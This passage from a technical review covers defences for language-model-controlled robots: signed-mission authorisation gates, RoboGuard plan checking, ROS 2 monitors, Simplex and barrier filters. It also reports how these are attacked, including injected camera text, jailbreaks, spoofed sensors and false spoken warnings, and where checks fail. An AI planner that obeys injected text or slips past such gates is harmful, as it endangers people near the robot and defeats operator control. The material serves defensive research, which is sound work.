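Chepuri and Srivastava write the set of actions that mission M authorises in state s at time t as Π_M(s, t). The set depends on the state because, for example, an action that is allowed before pickup may be forbidden after delivery. A separate safety gate computes S(s, a), which is 1 if action a is physically safe in that state and 0 otherwise. The controller carries out the action only if

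a ∈ Π_M(s, t) and S(s, a) = 1

### Which source may change which field

The planner's prompt mixes the operator's request with camera text, speech and retrieved documents. AuthGuard-R labels each value with its source, much as CaMeL does, and sets rules for what each source may change:

| Source | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Authenticated operator | Create or change the mission |
| Authorised supervisor | Approve exceptional or high-risk actions |
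| Trusted state estimation | Update facts such as the robot's position |
| Camera text, nearby speech, retrieved documents | Describe the surroundings |
| Planner | Propose actions |

If the camera shows an obstacle in the corridor, the planner can therefore choose another permitted route, but text in the camera's images cannot change the destination. This follows Liu and colleagues' suggestion that designers decide what each kind of text may change.

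In the hospital example, the label is almost redundant, because Station 103 doesn't match the signed destination, whatever its source. The rule matters more when the mission leaves something undecided. If a mission lets the robot return to base when its battery is low, the gate has to take the battery level from a trusted sensor. Otherwise, a sign that reads "battery low" could send the robot back to base.

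Software outside the model has to enforce these labels. In one of Steinberg and Gal's tests of false spoken warnings, the prompt marked the operator's speech as verified and the attacker's as unknown. Labelling the speech reduced the share of single warnings that stopped the robot from 11.8% to 4.9% for InternVL. The share hardly changed for GPT-5 Nano and rose by about two percentage points for Gemini and Qwen.

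### The delivery, check by check

Suppose the planner proposes at 14:10 to take the medicine to Station 103. The table shows the result of each check on its own:

| Check | Signed mission | Proposed action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and status | Valid and active | Same mission | Pass |
| Time | Before 14:30 | 14:10 | Pass |
| Robot | This robot | This robot | Pass |
| Type of action | Carry and deliver | Carry and deliver | Pass |
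| Object | The medicine package | The medicine package | Pass |
| Destination | Station 101 | Station 103 | Fail |
| Source of destination | Operator | Camera text | Fail |
| Physical safety | Not part of the mission | Clear route, normal speed | Pass |

The gate rejects the action if a single check fails. In practice, the safety gate would not need to run, because AuthGuard-R checks authorisation first. The robot can then stop and ask the operator what to do.

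### 109 rejections out of 109

Chepuri and Srivastava tested the gate with two planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small open model Qwen2.5 7B. Each planner received an approved mission and text from an untrusted channel, such as a printed note, meant to change the mission. Half of the trials used fixed templates for this text. In the other half, a second copy of the planner's model revised the text after reading the planner's reply.

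| Planner | Attack | Planner followed the change | Gate rejected the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Revised | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Revised | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |
| Total | | 109 of 240 | 109 of 109 |

The planners differed greatly in how often they followed the injected text, but the gate rejected every unauthorised action. The other 131 trials don't test the gate, because the planner never proposed what the attacker wanted.

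A perfect score is still compatible with some failures. Suppose the gate wrongly accepts a share p of unauthorised actions and the 109 are a random sample of them. It would then reject all 109 with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁹. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/109) ≈ 2.7%

However, the 109 actions were not a random sample. For each planner and method, the trials repeated six kinds of attack with ten random seeds each. The gate is deterministic, so it always gives the same verdict on the same action in the same circumstances. One kind of attack, which tried to make the planner use a capability the mission had not granted, never worked on either planner, so the live trials did not test the gate against it. If each of the other five kinds counted as only one distinct test, the same formula would give an upper bound of 45%.

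A real attacker also chooses what to try and can reuse any gap, as with the two rewordings that got through Dorzhiev's firewall. In these trials, the second model adjusted its text to the planner's replies, not to the gate's verdicts, so the trials did not test a deliberate search for gaps in the gate.

In an early run with Haiku, the gate accepted a return to base because the mission left out the intended condition that the battery be low. When Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition and replayed the action, the gate rejected it. If this action is one of the 109 and counts as a failure, the upper bound rises to about 4.3%.

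They also tried 11 attacks written by hand and seven legitimate actions. The researchers designed the attacks to be physically safe, so the safety gate alone accepted all 11. With AuthGuard-R added, the system rejected all 11 and accepted all seven legitimate actions. Seven is too few to show that the system rarely blocks legitimate actions, since the same formula gives an upper bound of 35% on that error rate.

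### What the proofs assume

Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker who controls the planner and every untrusted input cannot get an unauthorised action past the gate without breaking its cryptography. The attacker would have to forge a signature or find two missions with the same hash, a short digital fingerprint.

But the proof assumes that the gate correctly decides whether an action belongs to Π_M(s, t), which is the hard part on a real robot. The theorem mainly shows that a compromised planner cannot give itself new permissions.

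Other proofs cover the reuse of an old mission and the use of one robot's mission on another. They assume that nobody can roll back the gate's records or fake the robot's identity. Another proof shows that if both gates are correct, every action the robot carries out is authorised and safe. All the proofs assume that the operator's key stays secret, the clock and state estimate are right, and no command reaches the controller without passing through the gates.

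### When the mission or the map is wrong

The gate enforces whatever the operator signed, so if the mission allows delivery to any nurse station, the notice can send the medicine to Station 103 and the gate will accept it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends permissions that name the resource, the operation, the limits and the expiry time. According to the paper, detecting ambiguity when software converts a spoken or written request into such permissions still needs research.

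The gate also checks each action separately. If a mission permits movement along the public corridor, the gate could therefore let the robot drive up and down it until 14:30, unless the mission also limits the number of moves.

Even with an accurate mission, a robot can do the wrong thing if it mistakes one room or object for another. If its positioning software reports Station 101 when the robot is at Station 103, the gate will approve a delivery meant for Station 101 at the wrong station. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that leave the user's request unchanged but falsify the robot's description of the scene, for example by recording an object in the wrong place. In three simulated environments, the false records changed the robot's plans and, less often, its final actions. The study did not test AuthGuard-R, whose proofs assume that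 the trusted state has not been corrupted.

### If the notice is true

The gate cannot check whether Station 101 is really closed, and it rejects the new destination either way. An operator who confirms the closure can sign a new version of the mission with Station 103 as the destination, which invalidates the old version. Chepuri and Srivastava propose testing gates on pairs of changes that differ only in whether they are signed, because a gate that rejected every change would also block legitimate updates.

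The medicine delivery is on hold until the operator answers. If that takes half an hour, the deadline passes and the mission expires. A false notice can therefore still delay a delivery. The delay could be longer for high-risk actions, which may need approval from several people.

The operator could shorten the wait by authorising Station 103 in advance as an alternative. An attacker could then use a false notice to determine which of the two stations the robot goes to, unless the mission required a trusted source to confirm the closure. AuthGuard-R also allows a few emergency actions that the operator approves beforehand, such as stopping or asking for help. An attacker who only wants to halt the robot, as in Steinberg and Gal's tests, could try to trigger one of these.

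### Permission that changes during a movement

AuthGuard-R checks an action before it starts, but on a large machine one action can take many seconds, and the operator may withdraw permission in the meantime. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a check for this case, using a simulated excavator directed by a language model. Each approval covers one exact computed motion and works only once. The system checks permission again when the motion begins and then every 10 milliseconds. If the operator closes a dumping site, the excavator makes a controlled stop and curls its bucket to hold the soil.

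In tests, the approval system accepted all 120 legitimate requests, and none of 552 attacks caused an unauthorised motion. Of those attacks, 48 could not have caused one under any of the designs compared. A version that fully checked permission only at the approval stage let 120 attacks through. Automated attackers that received the system's decisions and reasons also failed in all 5,120 attempts. This is a harder test than AuthGuard-R has faced, although the attackers only varied attacks within predefined families.

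Stopping a loaded excavator involves a trade-off between limiting how much soil falls and keeping the machine steady. In simulation, when the site closed during dumping, up to 0.33 cubic metres of soil still fell there with monitoring, compared with 1.23 without it. Freezing the machine's target position reduced the maximum to 0.24 cubic metres, but when the machine was turning, this pushed the drive to its limit and made the machine swing back by 25 degrees. The simulation also paused the excavator while it computed the controlled stop, which took a median of 142 milliseconds, whereas a real machine would keep moving during that time.

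Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, describe a broader control layer that checks permissions, monitors actions, manages recovery and can require a person's approval. They prove that no request can bypass the checks, but the checks can still reach the wrong verdict. In 1,000 simulated trials, the checks let through 17 of 507 unauthorised actions. The layer detected 61.3% of violations that arose during execution, but this is little evidence of how well a real monitor would perform, because the researchers had set the simulated detection probability to an average of 60%.

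None of these three designs has controlled a physical robot in published tests. *ROSClaw* (2026), which connects OpenClaw agents to ROS 2 robots, has run on a Unitree Go2 near a volunteer, but its check is coarser. It allows only listed interfaces and limits the speed of direct movement commands. If the navigation interface is listed, the list alone would allow a command to go to either Station 101 or Station 103.

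The AuthGuard-R prototype is about 1,800 lines of Python that judge symbolic actions. On a ROS 2 robot, a developer would have to place it between the planner and the programs that carry out actions, and stop the planner from sending commands to those programs directly, which ROS 2 allows by default. Chepuri and Srivastava have not yet measured how much delay AuthGuard-R would add or how well it would work on a robot that has to keep changing its plan.

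## What stops an unsafe plan before it reaches the motors?

A signed mission can authorise a delivery without specifying how fast the robot may drive towards a person. Checks further down the autonomy stack have to set such limits. Some inspect a whole plan before the robot moves, some inspect each action when a program requests it, and the lowest-level checks limit the movement commands.

### A trusted model that never receives the user's request

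*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which checks the plans of robots directed by a language model. A second, trusted language model translates the robot's safety rules into specific constraints for its current surroundings. This model never receives the user's messages, so a hostile request cannot reach it directly. Ordinary software then checks the plan against the constraints.

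The designer first supplies general rules, such as not harming anyone and avoiding hazardous areas, and a list of functions that the planner may call. While the robot works, its mapping software maintains a graph of places and objects. The trusted model applies each rule to this graph and writes the result in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The software joins the results into one constraint:

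φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

Suppose the graph contains a loading dock with an open pit. For the rule about hazardous areas, the trusted model might write

G ¬goto(loading_dock)

where G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not". The software converts the constraint into a state machine and runs the proposed plan through it, one action at a time. A plan to visit the corridor and then the dock leaves the machine in an unacceptable state, so the plan fails.

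Ravichandran and colleagues describe this stage as finding a plan that follows the original as closely as safety allows. The algorithm they print is simpler and returns the whole plan if it passes or the safety constraint, φ_safe, if it fails, so it does not repair a plan with a single bad step. They prove that the output always satisfies φ_safe, but the proof does not cover whether the trusted model wrote the right constraint.

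### Results with and without RoboGuard

The tests used a planner based on GPT-4o and covered seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto a bystander. Each attack had 210 trials, with ten wordings of each behaviour in three kinds of simulated environment. Some attacks used jailbreaks, which are prompts that lead a model to ignore its safety training, including prompts found by RoboPAIR, an automated search. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

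| Attack on the planner | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, adapted to RoboGuard's inputs and outputs | – | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, with access to the internal state of RoboGuard and the map | – | 5.2% |

RoboGuard did not reduce success on ten harmless tasks. On a real wheeled robot, the RoboPAIR attack succeeded in all 35 trials without RoboGuard and in none with it. If those trials were independent, the attack's true success rate against RoboGuard could still be as high as about 8%.

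In one of the physical tests, the attacker told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot detected someone, the trusted model wrote a new constraint, and the software stopped the robot from approaching.

The remaining failures came from missing or incorrect constraints. In some trials, for example, the trusted model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. Removing step-by-step reasoning raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8% in one set of simulated offices.

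All these attacks came through the user's request. An attacker could also use signs or sensors to influence the trusted model, because it receives a map built from the robot's sensor data. Some attackers in the tests could read the map, but none falsified it. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised map would make RoboGuard fail. If the mapping software copied a sign's words into an object's label, those words would enter the trusted model's prompt. A fixed list of permitted labels would keep them out, but the map could still contain the wrong label from that list.

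### Monitoring actions on ROS 2

After a plan passes its checks, separate programs often carry out different parts of it. The navigation program may have no information about the arm's position, and the arm's program may not account for the robot's driving. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) describes a monitor that enforces rules across such programs.

ROS 2 handles long jobs, such as driving to a given point, as "actions". One program sends a goal, and another accepts or rejects it, reports progress and returns a result. The monitor intercepts these messages, tracks which goal each belongs to and sends them to a separate rule checker. It waits for the checker's verdict before forwarding a message.

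If a new goal breaks a rule, the monitor rejects it before it reaches the program that would carry it out. If that program has already accepted the goal, the monitor has to cancel it, because hiding only the progress reports would leave the robot moving.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested the monitor on a simulated wheeled robot with an arm. Their rules allowed the robot to start driving only with its arm in one of two compact positions. While it was driving, it could not start a new arm movement or open its gripper. They wrote the gripper rule as

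G(gripper_open_request ⇒ ¬navigation_active)

In one scenario, a program sent a command to open the gripper while the robot was carrying a box. The robot dropped the box without the monitor, but kept the gripper closed and continued driving when the monitor was running. In the other scenario, the monitor similarly blocked an arm movement. The demonstrations show that the rules work as intended, but neither involved an attacker.

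The monitor's delay depends on how many messages an action produces. It added about 5 to 8 milliseconds per action with one pair of programs and very short test actions, and about 20 milliseconds in the largest test. That delay is negligible for a drive that takes several seconds but too long for checking motor commands that arrive every few milliseconds. The rule checker in these tests approved everything, so real rules could take longer to check.

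The monitor also covers only the traffic that developers route through it. A hostile program could send a goal straight to the navigation program unless the ROS 2 security settings prevent this. A crash of the monitor could also let unchecked actions through. *AuthGuard-R* recommends making its own checking program a mandatory part of the path to the motors, so that the controller does not carry out an unchecked action when the checker fails.

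### A complex controller with a simple backup

A vision-language-action model's movement commands may be the only thing available to check. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes complete verification of realistic learned systems as infeasible and proposes the Simplex design to protect them during operation.

Simplex pairs a complex controller that nobody has fully verified with a simple backup, and adds a switch between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a collision-avoidance system on the F-16 fighter, where the pilot is the complex controller. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn and the aircraft went into a dive. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

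The switching rule depends on two sets of states. C_A contains every state that breaks no safety limit at that moment, and C_S contains the states from which the backup can keep the system within those limits. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour is still in C_A, because it has not hit anything, but it is not in C_S. At each step, the switch predicts the next state, x⁺, that the complex controller's command u would produce:

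- If x⁺ ∈ C_S, send u.
- Otherwise, send the backup command.

If the system starts in C_S and the prediction is accurate, the backup always takes over in time. But when engineers can verify only a small safe region, the switch intervenes earlier than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes this conservatism as a limit of switching rules that rely on precomputed certificates.

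For complicated machines, engineers often cannot write down C_S in full. The software can instead predict what would happen if the backup took over. Let R(t) be the set of all states that the robot could reach after time t under the backup, allowing for uncertainty. This reachable set has to satisfy

R(t) ⊆ C_A for 0 ≤ t ≤ T, and R(T) ⊆ C_b

where C_b is a smaller set of known safe states, such as standing still in a clear area. Looking further ahead makes more starting states usable, but the prediction becomes less accurate.

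A control barrier function allows a gentler intervention than a switch. It is a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside C_S and zero at its edge. The filter picks the command closest to the requested one that satisfies

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge, it may not fall at all. Researchers have started to place such filters behind vision-language-action models, as *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes.

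These guarantees hold only if the filter's settings suit the task and the surroundings. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports successful attacks on all seven filters tested, including on a real humanoid robot.

### A speed gate

A small example shows how these conditions work. A robot is driving towards a fixed obstacle 0.5 metres away. It needs 0.2 seconds to react and can brake at 2 m/s². At speed v, it travels 0.2v metres before it starts braking and v²/4 metres while it brakes, so it can stop in time only if

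0.2v + v²/4 ≤ 0.5

The robot can stop before hitting the obstacle at speeds up to about 1.07 m/s. If the planner commands 1.5 m/s, the robot would need 0.86 metres to stop and would still be moving at about 1.2 m/s when it hit the obstacle, so the gate cuts the speed to 1.07 m/s. The gate makes the same cut whether the command came from a poster, a poisoned memory or an ordinary planning error.

The gate has to keep lowering the limit as the robot gets closer:

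| Clearance | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 2 m | 2.46 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.64 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 1.07 m/s |
| 0.25 m | 0.68 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0.35 m/s |

If the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 1 m/s, the robot's speed limit at 0.5 metres drops from 1.07 to 0.38 m/s, because the person also covers part of the distance.

A barrier filter could use h = d − 0.2v − v²/4, where d is the clearance and v is the speed. If a robot is moving at 1 m/s towards a fixed obstacle one metre away, h is 0.55. A Simplex switch would not yet intervene. A filter with α(h) = h would require the robot to brake at 0.64 m/s² or more, while one with α(h) = 2h would still allow it to speed up slightly. A designer can therefore choose α so that the robot brakes early and gently, or later and harder.

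A planner can also respond to a refusal by proposing something else. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows why this weakens checks that judge each proposal separately. As with repeated injection attempts, the risk grows with each try. If a check wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten unsafe proposals gets through is about 40%.

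The speed gate avoids this problem because it calculates the permitted speeds before it checks the planner's request, so repeated requests for 1.5 m/s don't change the limit. Wan and colleagues prove that bounding the risk for every possible planner requires bounding the chance that the permitted set contains any unsafe action. The planner must also have no other route to the motors. If the gate's calculation is deterministic, the remaining statistical risk comes from its estimate of the robot's state.

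### When the clearance reading is false

If an attacker hides the obstacle from the LiDAR, the gate receives a clearance of 2 metres instead of 0.5. It then permits up to 2.46 m/s and passes the command for 1.5 m/s. The robot hits the obstacle even though the gate calculated the limit correctly from the clearance it received.

A better calculation would not help if a blocked path and a clear one produced the same readings. Wan and colleagues express this limit as

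α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is an upper bound on the chance that the gate permits an unsafe action, and 1 − β is how often it must permit a useful action when that action is safe. δ measures how well the gate's input distinguishes the safe situation from the unsafe one, from 0 (identical) to 1 (fully distinguishable). If a spoofer makes a blocked path look exactly like a clear one, δ is 0, and a gate that lets the robot drive in at least 90% of clear cases will also let it drive in at least 90% of these blocked ones.

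The gate therefore needs its own sensor. An ultrasonic sensor connected directly to the gate, for example, might still report 0.5 metres. If the gate uses the smaller of the two readings, the limit returns to 1.07 m/s, and the attacker has to falsify both readings to raise it. A second LiDAR would be a weaker choice, because the same laser might fool both. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the Simplex idea to perception, similarly argues for combining different algorithms or types of sensor, because identical copies can share a fault.

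Using the smaller reading makes the robot easier to halt, because an attacker needs to falsify only one sensor to fake an obstacle.

The gate and the backup also have to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system fault crashes the gate or the backup, the protection fails. An attacker who controls the computer that runs all three could disable them, which is a reason to put the gate on separate hardware.

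### False warnings

An attacker may want only to stop the robot. Steinberg and Gal call this semantic denial of service, and they used spoken warnings to halt simulated home robots. They compared seven sets of instructions for the language model, with one that trusted the audio as the baseline. The table shows averages across four models for the five most effective warnings. "Any disruption" includes false alerts to people and pauses to acknowledge the warning.

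| Instruction to the model | Robot stopped | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the audio | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| Act only on registered voices | 57.8% | 69.5% |
| Check the warning against the camera image | 30.6% | 49.7% |
| Become cautious, but do not stop completely | 24.2% | 53.0% |
| Reason through a four-step check | 22.0% | 42.3% |
| Distrust all audio | 11.7% | 40.9% |
| Wait for three warnings within five seconds | 9.1% | 40.9% |

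The second column somewhat overstates the attacker's effect, because Qwen often paused to acknowledge audio even when there was no attack. But the defences clearly reduced full stops more than disruption. The rule about registered voices did little because the model receives a transcript and cannot recognise a voice from it, so the speech recogniser would have to do that. The rule requiring three warnings did best against a single warning, but an attacker with a loudspeaker can easily play three.

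False warnings stopped the models more often in four-turn conversations than in single decisions. In four-turn conversations without a defence, Qwen stopped on 87.0% of the turns with a false warning, compared with 28.2% for single decisions. InternVL's rate rose from 17.6% to 78.2%. Steinberg and Gal suggest that a model's earlier reasoning about safety makes it more likely to stop again.

A version of Qwen with its safety training largely removed stopped in 14.5% of attacks, compared with 13.8% for the normal version, so the weakness does not seem to come from that training. The altered model was also disruptive without any attack and no longer responded to genuine hazards.

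False warnings stopped the robot less often when its camera could contradict them. Across all models and defences, a false report of a spill stopped the robot in 2.4% of trials, compared with 10.9% for a false report of an overheating motor. A robot could also check for overheating if its safety software could read the motor's temperature. Steinberg and Gal recommend checks of this kind outside the language model, including hardware interlocks and voice authentication, but did not test them.

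Attackers can also freeze a robot without a warning. FreezeVLA, which Steinberg and Gal cite, makes small changes to camera images that stop vision-language-action models from producing actions, with a success rate of 76.2%. A speed gate would not prevent this, because a stationary robot never exceeds a speed limit. Liu and colleagues warn more generally that a monitor at the end of the stack may detect danger only after an attack has made the robot unavailable.

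### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping can itself cause harm. A legged robot that freezes mid-stride may fall, and cutting the power can make a machine drop its load, according to *Physical AI* (2026). A car that stops in a traffic lane may cause a crash behind it. A drone that cuts its motors will fall, and one that hovers will eventually run out of power.

The designer therefore has to choose the backup's safe states for the particular machine. Hobbs and colleagues give three examples: a ground vehicle that stops in a safe place, a fixed-wing aircraft that circles, and a spacecraft that moves into a safe orbit. A car's safe states might include stopping on the hard shoulder but not in the fast lane. Reaching the hard shoulder takes longer than braking, so the car needs reliable sensing for longer after the alarm.

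*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes four fallbacks for a robot that has no permitted action left. The software tries them in order until one succeeds:

1. Stop with a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
2. Reverse to the last state in which the robot had a permitted action.
3. Search for a new plan, with more options and a shorter horizon.
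4. Ask a person to take control remotely.

The first step assumes that braking is safe in every state the robot is meant to operate in, so a walking robot or an aircraft would need a different first step. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* also recommends reporting how often a robot uses each fallback. Without that figure, a low collision rate could just mean that the robot hardly ever moves.

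A robot may have something to finish before it can stop safely. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, a household robot that receives a new task while carrying a hot drink should first put the drink down. A person also needs time to take over, and if that takes longer than the remaining safety margin, the robot needs a safe way to wait.

Less drastic responses can keep the robot useful. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists reducing speed, shrinking the work area and switching off skills that depend on a doubtful sensor. It recommends that the robot return to normal operation only after the problem has been resolved and someone has renewed its authority to act.

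This rule has a drawback during an attack. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched systems, which stay on the backup until a separate release condition is met, from unlatched ones, which return control as soon as the state is safe again. If a person has to release a latched robot, one brief false warning can stop it until somebody arrives. An unlatched robot recovers sooner, but an attacker can keep interrupting it.

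The F-16 system shows how much false alarms can matter. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. False alarms matter less for a lift door, because an unnecessary stop is a nuisance but closing on a person is dangerous.

### What the safety standards cover

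Robot-safety standards were developed mainly to address accidents. According to Feng and colleagues, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related control systems, and ISO 10218, a standard for industrial robots, address harm from random hardware failures and systematic software faults. ISO/TS 15066, which covers robots that work alongside people, adds limits on force, pressure and energy. Steinberg and Gal report that neither ISO 10218 nor ISO/TS 15066 addresses attacks that exploit how a language model interprets audio input.

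According to Steinberg and Gal, ISO 10218 and IEC 61508 expect safety systems to give more weight to several independent signs of danger than to one. An attacker can exploit this principle by playing different false warnings through a single loudspeaker.

Other provisions would still help when an input is false. If a robot's hardware limits its force, a falsified clearance cannot raise that limit, so a collision should do less damage. ISO/TS 15066 also provides for a monitored stop while an operator is present and lets the robot resume automatically under defined conditions. Automatic restart could shorten the interruption after a brief false detection, but an attacker who sustained the false signal could still keep the robot stopped.

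ASTM's standard F3269 covers the Simplex approach for unmanned aircraft. It allows several backups for different dangers, such as the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. When two of these dangers arise together, a manoeuvre that avoids the ground might take the aircraft into a no-fly zone. Hobbs and colleagues describe the best way to combine such backups as an open research question.
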